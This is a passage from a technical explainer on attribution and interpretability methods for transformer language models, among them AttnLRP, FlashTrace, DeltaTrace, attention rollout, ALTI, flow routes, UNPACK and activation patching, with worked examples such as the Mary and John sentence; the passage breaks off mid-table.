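Where an attention weight multiplies a value vector, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. This equal split is a convention that the model's computation doesn't require. The weight's half then has to pass back through the softmax to the queries and keys, which is difficult because softmax gives nonzero outputs even when its inputs are all zero. With four scores of zero, for example, every position gets a weight of 0.25 that no input accounts for. Achtibat and colleagues use gradient times input for this one step and treat the remainder as a bias. AttnLRP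 thus gives up exact conservation of relevance so that it can trace how inputs affect the attention weights.

LRP can also score internal components. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues designed RelP to predict the results of activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one component's activation with its value from another prompt and reruns the model. Doing this for every component is slow. Attribution patching, a faster approximation, multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, and RelP puts an LRP coefficient in place of the gradient:

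$$\hat c(n) = \big(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\big) \cdot \rho_n$$

Here $n_{\text{original}}$ and $n_{\text{patch}}$ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and $\rho_n$ is the factor by which LRP would multiply the activation to get its relevance.

They compared both approximations with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the Mary and John sentence, where one prompt in each pair has the two names swapped. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for the gradient version and 0.956 for RelP. Both methods take two forward passes and one backward pass, so the difference comes from the propagation rules.

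RelP improved less on attention outputs, and it uses the simpler rule that holds attention weights constant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest a more careful choice of rules for attention might help. RelP also requires an analyst to choose suitable rules for each model architecture, whereas a plain gradient doesn't need any.

### Why this token and not another

An analyst can explain a mistake with a contrastive target, the wrong token's logit minus the right one's. It isolates the choice between the two, as with "Mary" and "John":

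$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{right}} = h \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}})$$

where $h$ is the final vector and each $u$ is a token's unembedding vector. An input token with positive relevance pushed the model toward the error, and one with negative relevance pushed it toward the correct token.

Most work of this kind uses short, artificial prompts. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) instead applies AttnLRP to mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four ordinary benchmarks, covering instruction following, mathematics, programming and long tasks for AI agents. The agent prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

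They first had to find the token where each answer went wrong. Four language models proposed candidates, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that would correct the answer if it replaced the wrong one. They required the wrong token's logit to be at least 1 higher than the alternative's, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable. Only about a fifth of 926 failures met these conditions (40.7% in mathematics and between 17% and 21% on the other benchmarks), so the results cover only mistakes that depend on one identifiable token.

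In one case, the user asked for a travel itinerary without commas. After "In the land of thy golden halls", Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where " and" would have obeyed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt had no negative relevance, so it did not push the model away from the comma, though it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B. In another case, a function had to list the even digits between `a` and `b`, regardless of which was larger. Qwen3-0.6B started the loop at `a` instead of the smaller of the two, and much of the relevance fell on an earlier "(a" that should not have affected the choice.

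On the instruction, agent and programming benchmarks, the token scores alone showed such a pattern in most cases. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant token. Masking the highest-scoring tokens, about two on average, was enough to stop the model from producing the wrong token, which is good evidence that the masked tokens had influenced the output. The scores are less useful for explaining why the model went wrong. Finding that "commas" had no effect nearly restates the error, and the analyst must already know which word should have mattered.

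Some errors became clearer only when Tan and colleagues traced relevance between layers. After repeating a request, one model should have written an opening double bracket, but it wrote "First". Relevance from the bracket token overtook that from "First" at layer 16, but "First" gained more in several later layers and ended 5.25 logits ahead.

Many of the mathematical errors stayed unexplained even then. In one, after writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 was approximately 1.4, Qwen3-0.6B chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Token scores can show which digits of the problem the model used, but the mistake was in how it used them. Tan and colleagues think explaining it may require tracing individual neurons. They also say their method cannot handle errors that build up over several steps, because it starts from a single token.

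### Reasoning models and FlashTrace

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Information from the prompt can then reach the answer through this reasoning, and attribution from the answer alone tends to stop there. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* by applying AttnLRP to Qwen3 8B on a task with several facts hidden in a long text. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the relevance rose from roughly 80% to over 90%. The top-scoring 10% of the input contained 26% of the input tokens known to matter when the model answered directly, but under 10% of them when it reasoned first.

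These scores may be correct, since the answer does depend most directly on the last few steps of reasoning, but they don't show which part of the prompt led to those steps. Finding that out requires attributing the reasoning tokens too, and standard methods need a separate pass for each one. Pan and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients can take more than 10 hours for a response of 5,000 tokens.

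Their method, FlashTrace, builds on Ferrando and Voita's flow routes and measures contribution by vector length. If a component adds $z$ to a sum $y$, its score is

$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z\rVert_1\big)$$

which is how much shorter $y$ would be without $z$, with length measured as the sum of absolute values. To explain many tokens at once, FlashTrace adds up their vectors and treats the sum as a single target. This saves time because the vector $v_j$ that a head copies from position $j$ is the same whichever later token reads it:

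$$\sum_{i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i} \alpha_{ij}$$

The program can add the attention weights first and then do the expensive vector calculation once for each source token.

FlashTrace then works backward in hops. The first hop attributes the answer to the prompt and reasoning tokens. The second attributes the reasoning to earlier tokens, weighting each reasoning token by its score from the first. If the first hop assigns 10% to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second assigns 40% of the reasoning's share to the prompt, the prompt's total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46. The other 54% stays on the reasoning tokens unless the analyst adds more hops. Pan and colleagues used one extra hop in their main experiments.

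With a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took more than 38 minutes. On tasks that required following a chain of variable assignments through a text, the 10% of tokens it scored highest included 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens, and no other method exceeded about 25%. FlashTrace is an approximation, however, and on a set of multi-step questions, a slower version that traced every reasoning token separately did about 6 to 10% better on two tests of faithfulness.

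Pan and colleagues say the score measures how much of a token's information reaches the target, which is different from the token's causal effect. The score is never negative, so it cannot identify words that counted against the response. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses influence on which positions the heads attend to, much as the simpler LRP rule does.

Following only a few hops can miss evidence that reaches the output through many weak paths. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that reasons about images, in which the important clue was an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 image pieces, following the strongest path ranked it 51st, and adding up all paths through the reasoning ranked it 2nd. The sum has a finite number of terms because a token can only influence later ones, and a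 single matrix calculation gives the total.

### DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, introduced in October 2026, starts from a measured effect. It keeps the model's response $y$, including the reasoning, exactly as the model wrote it. It then computes the response's log-probability twice, once with the original prompt $x_1$ and once with a version $x_0$ in which an end-of-text marker replaces every token to be explained:

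$$\Delta F = \log p(y \mid x_1) - \log p(y \mid x_0)$$

The task is to divide $\Delta F$ among the masked tokens. The reasoning is part of the target, so there is no need to trace hops through it. If a word in the prompt led the model to a reasoning step, masking that word makes the step less probable, and the word gets credit for it. The scores therefore measure support for the whole response, and a long chain of reasoning can contribute far more to the total than a short answer does.

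An ordinary gradient cannot divide $\Delta F$ exactly, because the slope at the original prompt need not match the average slope between the two prompts. DeltaTrace has both runs, so it uses the average slope, or secant, at every step:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

where $a$ is the input to an operation, $h$ is its output, and the subscripts stand for the original and masked runs. In the toy example, P and Q bring the sum from 0 to 8 while the capped output goes from 0 to 4. The gradient at 8 is zero, but the secant slope is ½, so P gets 6 × ½ = 3 and Q gets 2 × ½ = 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same result here, but it needs many points along the line.

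In attention, the weight and the value can both change between the runs. DeltaTrace multiplies each one's change by the other's average across the runs. If a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and a value from 1 to 5, their product rises from 0.2 to 3.0, a change of 2.8. The value's share is its change times the average weight, 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, and the weight's share is its change times the average value, 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which add up to 2.8. DeltaTrace propagates the weight's share back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

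One backward pass combines these slopes. A token's score is the change in its embedding multiplied by the combined slope, and the scores of all tokens add up to exactly $\Delta F$. Scores can be positive or negative, and adding the scores of the tokens in a sentence or passage gives the score of that sentence or passage.

More than one division gives the exact total. For example, the whole interaction between weight and value could be assigned to just one of them. A token's score also does not measure how the output would change if only that token were removed. P scores 3, but removing only P lowers the output by 2. Measuring that effect requires a separate comparison for each token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing the response's probability with and without one prompt token.

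Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. One test, RISE, masks the highest-scoring tokens first and measures how quickly the response's probability falls. A faster fall gives a lower, better score. DeltaTrace had the best score of seven methods on 10 tasks. Its largest gain over FlashTrace was in mathematics, where it scored 0.232 and FlashTrace scored 0.349. FlashTrace had the best score on the other three tasks, in which the model had to look up two, four or eight items in a long text. RISE suits DeltaTrace because it masks tokens with the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline.

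On the six tasks that involved finding facts in a long text, DeltaTrace's top 10% of tokens included 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace's did. The two methods took about the same time. DeltaTrace also has rules for Gated DeltaNet, a type of layer that stores earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. On Qwen3.5-9B, which mixes these layers with ordinary attention, DeltaTrace had a better RISE score than FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks.

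Comparisons like these depend heavily on the set-up. On one of the variable-assignment tasks, Pan and colleagues reported that AttnLRP found 21% of the relevant tokens and FlashTrace found 70%. Liang and colleagues used the same task and the same limit of 10% of tokens, but they attributed only the answer and ranked only the words of the passage. They reported 83% for AttnLRP, 72% for FlashTrace and 94% for DeltaTrace.

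## Following information through attention layers

Only attention heads move information between positions. How much a token contributes through a head depends on both its attention weight, which the model computes on every run, and the size of the vector the head multiplies by that weight. Tracing a token's influence by attention weights alone can therefore be misleading. Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.8 and token B a weight of 0.2, and A's vector has size 0.5 while B's has size 4. Then A contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and B contributes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, twice as much as A despite having a quarter of the weight.

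### Attention as explanation

The argument over whether attention weights explain a prediction began with models simpler than transformers. In 2019, many text classifiers consisted of a recurrent network, which reads words one after another, and a single attention layer that combined the network's outputs. Developers often highlighted the words with the highest weights as the reason for a classification.

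In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explained a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing them should change the predictions. They found that neither was consistently true. On a set of film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and gradients, another measure of importance, was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative review, the weights were concentrated on the word "waste", but the classifier gave the review the same score when Jain and Wallace used a different set of weights concentrated on "was".

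Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained component computes the weights, and Jain and Wallace had replaced its output separately for each review without showing that any trained model would produce those weights. The classifier also reduces a review of about 179 words to one number, so many different weightings are bound to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard the model's own weighting as one possible explanation, not necessarily the only one.

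They also tested whether the attention weights hold information about which words matter. They transferred the weights from a trained classifier to a simpler network that processes each word separately. When identifying patients with diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.753 out of 1 with the classifier's weights and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. On a second medical dataset, however, that model's weights did as well as the original classifier's. A high score means that the weights pick out useful words, but it doesn't prove that the original classifier relied on those words.

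Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should prefer attention to saliency methods for finding which input tokens mattered, since saliency methods exist for that purpose. One reason is that attention can require less computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits a linear model that uses attention weights to predict how a response would change without a given part of the input. Its scores were competitive with those of a much more compute-intensive method that removes parts of every prompt it explains, but they miss effects that depend on interactions between tokens. Obtaining the weights can also take extra computation, since fast implementations of attention never store them and an analyst has to recompute them.

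### Rollout and maximum flow

Information is harder to trace through many attention layers because, after the first one, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions. A large weight on "store" in layer 8 therefore applies to everything the vector at "store" has gathered by then. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. Above the third layer, its attention weights were almost uniform and showed no interpretable pattern.

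Their first solution, attention rollout, multiplies the weights along each path through the layers and adds up the paths. The residual stream also carries every vector straight up to the next layer. Rollout allows for this by averaging each layer's table of weights $A^\ell$ with the identity matrix $I$:

$$\hat A^{\ell} = \tfrac12 A^{\ell} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{L}\,\hat A^{L-1}\cdots \hat A^{1}$$

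Each row of $R$ gives each input token's share of the final vector at one position. For simplicity, Abnar and Zuidema first average the attention weights of all heads in each layer.

Take two tokens and two layers, and let the first token attend only to itself. The second token's weights on the first and second tokens are (0.6, 0.4) in layer 1 and (0.2, 0.8) in layer 2. Averaging with the identity turns these rows into (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9), and the product is

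$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.37 & 0.63\end{pmatrix}$$

The first token therefore has a share of 0.37 in the second token's final vector. Of this, 0.1 arrived in layer 2. The other 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 arrived in layer 1 and stayed in the stream.

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and computes the most that could pass from an input token to a later vector. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the calculation uses the minimum weight along the path instead of the product. In the example, the two paths from the first token can carry 0.1 and 0.3, for a maximum flow of 0.4, and the maximum for the second token is 0.7. These figures add up to more than one because each is calculated as if its token had the whole network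 to itself. The computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a prompt ten times as long takes 10,000 times as much computation.

On the verb task, the final scores from both methods had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the effect of blanking out each token, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights. But both methods leave out the vectors that the weights multiply, and the equal split between attention and the residual stream is an assumption.

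Rollout also favours early tokens in models where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which includes nearly all current language models. Abnar and Zuidema, whose own model used attention in both directions, warn about this. For example, if the second of two tokens divides its attention equally between the two in every layer, it keeps three quarters of its own share at each layer. Whatever the two words are, after 12 layers the second token has $0.75^{12}$, or about 3%, and the first has 97%.

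Depth can also erase differences between positions. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, point out that rollout multiplies tables whose rows each sum to one, and the rows of such a product can converge to the same values. Rollout then ranks the input tokens in nearly the same way at every position. In their transformers, which predicted people's ages from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to describe how attention spreads information and caution against reading its scores as explanations of a prediction.

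In *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026), Lee and Clark prove that one token's sensitivity to an earlier one is at most a constant times the matching entry of $(I + A^{L})\cdots(I + A^{1})$. This product is the rollout table without the halving, so a rollout score sets an upper limit on sensitivity but doesn't estimate it. Lee and Clark also distinguish the direct path between two tokens from the indirect paths through the tokens in between, which they call the runway. Even if a token lowers its own attention to an earlier token, it can't separate out what the intermediate tokens have already absorbed from that earlier token.

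Researchers still use attention graphs, for example to study long chains of reasoning. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, average the weights over heads and layers and link tokens directly to one another. Much of the attention in such a graph leads to tokens that never affect the answer. Their method, FlowTracer, therefore starts by computing how much of each token's influence can reach the answer:

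$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

Here $W_{ik}$ is the average weight that a later token $k$ gives to token $i$, and $h$ is the influence that reaches the answer, set to 1 at the end point. A token with no path to the answer has an $h$ of 0, so it gets no flow. FlowTracer then sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer through the rescaled links $W'$ and ranks tokens by how much flow passes through each one.

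Dong and colleagues tested the ranking on school-level mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They chose 20% of the tokens, blocked attention to them and let the model continue. Blocking attention to the highest-flow tokens changed the answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for the lowest-flow ones. High-flow tokens were often punctuation, line breaks, operators and repeated variable names. Some of this gap is expected, because FlowTracer selects tokens by attention and the test blocks attention. Because FlowTracer merges the layers, its graph can also include impossible routes, such as one that enters a token's stream in layer 20 and leaves it in layer 15.

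### Weights multiplied by vectors

A head's weights are easy to correct for the size of the vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, score the link from position $j$ to position $i$ by the length of what the head writes:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)\rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after the value and output matrices (a bias term is left out here).

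Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, a 12-layer Google model that reads text in both directions. BERT puts a separator token between passages, and earlier researchers had noticed that many heads give it very large weights, but that changing those weights hardly affects the model's predictions. One proposed explanation was that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to copy. The new measurements support this. The vectors that heads read from the separator are very short, and they tended to be shorter where the weight was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Multiplying a large weight by such a short vector gives a small result, so the head writes little. Commas and full stops showed the same pattern more weakly.

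BERT also gives common words less influence by making their vectors shorter. Attention heads read longer vectors from rarer words (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06), so a map of the weights alone would miss this effect.

Length also gave cleaner results for a German-to-English translation model, in which earlier researchers had tried to use attention weights to match words across the two languages. In one case, when the model had just written "a" and was about to write "student", its earlier layers drew mostly on "ein" ("a") and its later layers mostly on "Schüler" ("student").

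However, length ignores direction. If a head reads (5, 0) from one position and (−5, 0) from another with equal weights, both positions get the same high score even though the two vectors cancel out. The measure also covers only the attention heads. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) covers the whole layer, including the feed-forward block, with a method called Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the layer's output at another position changes.

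### Attention times gradient

A head can also write a long vector that later layers ignore. To find out which links matter for a particular output, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, multiply each attention weight by its gradient:

$$I^{\ell}_{ij} = \left|\,\sum_h \alpha^{h}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha^{h}_{ij}}\,\right|$$

The sum runs over the heads $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. As with gradient times input, the product estimates the effect of reducing the weight to zero. For example, a weight of 0.3 with a gradient of −2 scores 0.6. Heads with opposite effects on the loss cancel in the sum, but the results were similar when the researchers took absolute values before adding.

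They used the score to study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might contain a few film reviews, each followed by the label "Positive" or "Negative", and end with a new review for the model to label. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the strongest flow in the early layers ran from the text of each example to its label word. In the later layers, it ran from the label words to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The label words therefore seemed to collect information about their examples and then pass it on.

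Wang, Li and colleagues tested the first half of this account by preventing the label words from attending to earlier text. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the model's output considerably. Blocking it in the last five layers had little effect, as did isolating randomly chosen words instead. Their evidence for the second half was correlational. In the later layers, the label word that received more attention from the final position tended to be the one the model predicted.

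"Label Words are Anchors" also tests replacing the examples in the prompt with stored vectors, mainly those of the label words. The model then ran 1.8 times as fast and lost little accuracy. This is better evidence than the correlation that these vectors hold the information the model needs, since it could still do the task without access to most of the example text. The experiments cover short classification prompts and two models from 2019 and 2021, so larger models may handle longer or less regular examples differently.

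### ALTI

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) combines rollout with a better measure of contribution. Its method, ALTI, splits the output of an attention layer into one vector for each input position. Because the split includes the residual stream and the normalisation step, ALTI can measure the residual stream's share instead of fixing it at half.

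ALTI scores each vector by how close it is to the sum of the vectors, instead of by its length, so the score depends on the vector's direction as well. It measures distance by adding up absolute differences, because squaring them, as the usual formula does, would let the few unusually large numbers in transformer vectors dominate the result. It then multiplies the layers' tables of scores together, as rollout does.

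ALTI gives each input token a share, which doesn't show whether the token made a prediction more or less likely. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, a version that adds this information. At each layer, it computes how much the vector read from each position adds to a chosen logit, then uses the ALTI shares to divide that amount among the input tokens. Suppose two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit for "time", and the word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second. Then "upon" gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

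After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gave "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have". ALTI-Logit traced the difference mainly to "report", the word the verb must agree with. Gradients and token removal disagreed with each other, and neither identified "report" as the main source. However, ALTI-Logit's contributions can be positive or negative only in the final step, from a layer to the logit. The ALTI shares for the layers below are never negative, so a token that suppressed another token's information in those layers can still get a positive share.

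### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita kept ALTI's measure of closeness but used it to search for individual routes. Their graph has two nodes for each position and layer, one for the vector after attention and one for the vector after the feed-forward block. Attention edges connect each position to itself and to earlier positions. The other edges represent the feed-forward blocks and the residual stream.

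Every node's vector $y$ is a sum of incoming vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and the importance of each is

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}, \qquad \text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1\big)$$

Proximity, which FlashTrace later adopted, is how much shorter $y$ would be without $z_j$, with length again the sum of absolute values.

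The vectors (3, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) add up to (3, 2), which has an L1 length of 5. The last column of the table is for an analyst who is interested in the second number minus the first, as if these were the logits of "Mary" and "John".

| Vector | Distance from (3, 2) | Proximity | Importance | Effect on second number minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | 4 | 2/3 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
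| (−1, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The vector (−1, 0) opposes the others. Removing it would give a longer sum, (4, 2), so the vector's proximity would be negative, and the formula sets it to zero. An opposing vector therefore disappears from the graph, however much it changed the result. Importance also measures a vector's contribution to the node's whole vector, not its effect on the prediction. In this example, the most important vector lowers the quantity of interest, and the only vector that raises it has an importance of zero.

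The search works from the top down:

1. Start at the last position after the last layer.
2. Split the vector there into the feed-forward block's output and the residual stream, and keep each part whose importance exceeds a threshold.
3. Split the vector after attention into the residual stream and one vector for each combination of head and source position. Drop those below the threshold, rescale the rest, and add up the heads that connect the same two positions.
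4. Move to every node that is still connected, and repeat until the search reaches the embeddings.

For the Mary and John sentence, Ferrando and Voita drew the graph with a threshold of 0.04. Because the threshold applies to each edge separately, a long route can stay in the graph even if almost nothing passes along its full length. Two consecutive edges of 0.05 would both stay, although their product is only 0.0025. But 30 edges of 0.03 would all be removed, although together they account for 90% of a vector. Feed-forward blocks usually score higher than attention heads, in part because the method keeps each block whole but divides attention into many small pieces.

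In GPT-2 small, the routes ran largely through the heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified by patching. Several other heads also appeared in almost every graph. Ferrando and Voita counted how often each head appeared, then did the same for sentences with three names, none repeated. The extra heads were just as common there, so subtracting one count from the other removed them. Previous-token heads, which read from the position just before the current one, belong to the circuit found by patching but were important in both kinds of sentence, so they are probably general-purpose heads that this task also uses.

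Patching always requires a contrasting prompt, while flow routes require one only when an analyst subtracts a baseline to isolate the heads specific to a task. This made it easy to compare two baselines for the task with start and end years, one with start years ending in "01" and the other with start years ending in "00". Only the second revealed the relevant heads. Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on such choices. Their own method has the same weakness when used to isolate task-specific heads, although its graph for a single prompt does not depend on a baseline.

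Finding flow routes is also fast because it takes one forward pass and no backward pass. Ferrando and Voita processed 50 Mary and John prompts in 5 seconds, which they compare with the 8 minutes reported by the developers of ACDC, an automated patching method. Finding flow routes also leaves the model intact, so backup heads don't take over and hide the role of the original ones. For the same reason, it can't show what the model would do without a head.

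This speed allowed Ferrando and Voita to look for general patterns in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,000 sentences of web text. Previous-token heads were nearly always by far the most important heads in their layers. In the lower layers, heads that join the pieces of a split word also ranked high. Some heads that barely mattered for ordinary text were among the most important for addition problems. Heads that were active on code tended to write vectors pointing toward technical words such as "iOS" and "Xcode".

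Most layers added almost nothing to the residual stream of the first full stop in a text, and later positions attended to it much as they attend to the start-of-text token. This happened even in "For the second game in a row, St. Thomas", where the full stop only marks an abbreviation. Ferrando and Voita suggest checking whether this causes errors in the model's output.

### Tracing why a head attends where it does

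Flow routes treat the attention weights as constants, as does *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces the internal features of an image generator. Its graphs show where information flows through attention but not why the model attends there.

In the Mary and John sentence, the missing part is essential because the S-inhibition heads act through the name-mover heads' queries. A flow graph can still include the S-inhibition heads, because their output is part of the vector at that position. But it has no edge from them to the queries, so it doesn't show that they redirect the name-mover heads.

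In May 2026, Chen, van Stein and Plaat, in *Every Component is a Lookup*, introduced a method called UNPACK that adds these edges. It relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Before softmax, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the query at $i$ multiplied by the key at $j$, and the key splits into one part for each component that wrote to position $j$:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_c q_i \cdot \big(c_j W_K\big)$$

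where $c_j$ is what component $c$ wrote at $j$ and $W_K$ is the key matrix. (The formula leaves out a constant scaling factor, and UNPACK holds the normalisation scale fixed.) The query splits in the same way. Adding the same amount to the score of every position leaves the attention weights unchanged, so a component matters only if it raises some scores more than others. UNPACK measures this by the standard deviation of its contributions across positions.

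To explain a prediction, UNPACK starts with each component's direct effect on the logit. It divides a head's effect among the positions it read from, then among the earlier components that shaped the queries, keys and values. The main experiments split credit equally among these three pathways, a convention similar to AttnLRP's equal split between attention weights and values. UNPACK treats a feed-forward block like attention, as a lookup in which each neuron has a fixed key and value. It repeats the process down to the embeddings, assigning positive or negative credit. Other methods, such as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), assign credit to the queries and keys by differentiating the softmax.

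Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on 100 Mary and John prompts in GPT-2 small. In the best version, which traced credit through all three pathways, "Mary" got the most credit of any token in 97% of the prompts. With keys alone, the figure fell to 21%. This comparison between versions of UNPACK shows the value of following all three pathways, but it doesn't measure the method's advantage over flow routes.

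They also started the search from particular heads to see whether it would find three connections that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had established by intervention. One involves induction heads, which attend to the position after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

| Receiving heads | Pathway | Expected source | Median rank of source | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover | Queries | S-inhibition heads | 1 | 100% of searches |
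| S-inhibition | Values | Duplicate-token heads | 1 | 95% |
| Induction | Keys | Previous-token heads | 3 | 98% |

UNPACK recovered all three. With frozen attention weights, an analyst could find the second connection, which runs through values, but not the other two.

The method also distinguishes the two occurrences of "John". When it was used to explain the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary", the first "John" got 22.2% of the positive credit and the second got 7.3%. In control sentences without a repeated name, a name in the second position got 23.9% when it was the target. Repetition therefore seems to cancel most of the second "John"'s support for predicting "John", which fits that token's role as the trigger for the S-inhibition heads. The first occurrence also got more credit than the second in all five Pythia models that Chen and colleagues tested, which range from 160 million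 to 6.9 billion parameters.

UNPACK can also handle the start-of-text token, which receives a lot of attention in many heads. In ten prompts, the vector that the name-mover heads read from this token was nearly unrelated to their output, with a cosine similarity of 0.08 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.93 for "Mary". The best version of UNPACK divides credit among tokens according to this alignment, so the start token gets little credit despite its large attention weight.

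All these tests use one task whose answer researchers already knew. When UNPACK ranks components by total credit, feed-forward blocks and early heads can score high just because many paths pass through them. The expected heads ranked highest only after Chen and colleagues restricted each search to the right pathway, which an analyst wouldn't know on an unfamiliar task. The number of paths also grows quickly with depth, so the program has to discard weak ones. The 6.9-billion-parameter model already took much longer to prepare than GPT-2 small.

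## Testing a route by changing what flows along it

The methods so far mostly attribute shares of a model's output to its inputs or components. An intervention instead changes something inside the model, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how the output changes. If changing a head's output changes the answer, the head was a cause of that answer under those conditions, which attention weights alone can't establish.

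### Activation patching

The most common intervention is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the same activation from a run on another prompt. Take these two prompts:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- Altered: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

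1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the altered prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one head, with its saved value. The later layers compute their outputs from the replaced value.

The result is the share of the logit difference that the patch restores:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{altered}}}$$

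where $D$ is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Suppose $D$ is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the altered run and 0.6 in the patched run. The patch restored (0.6 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.6 of the difference. The experimenter then repeats the third run for every other head, or for whatever parts are of interest.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, did this for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, one layer and position at a time, with an almost identical pair of prompts. In the early layers, the patches that restored the answer were at the name in the second clause. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved directly from that name to the last position. Those layers contain the S-inhibition heads, which carry the signal about the repeated name to the end of the sentence.

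The experiment locates information about which name the second clause repeats, but it doesn't show how the model uses that information. Nanda points out that the results would look the same if heads in layers 7 and 8 copied the name itself and a later head then ruled it out. The experiment also doesn't show how the model detects that the text is English or predicts that a name should come next, because the two prompts share those properties. The prompts are matched deliberately, to separate the choice between the names from everything else the model is doing.

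A high share can still mislead. In the example above, a patch that set all the logits to zero would make $D$ zero and so "restore" 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore advise checking the two names' logits separately. They still prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

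### Restoring and breaking

Patching can also go the other way, from the altered run into the clean one. Moving a clean activation into the altered run (denoising) tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. Moving an altered activation into the clean run (noising) tests whether the model needs the original. The two tests can disagree, as they do when a later component C depends on A and B:

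| How C works | Restore only A | Break only A |
|---|---|---|
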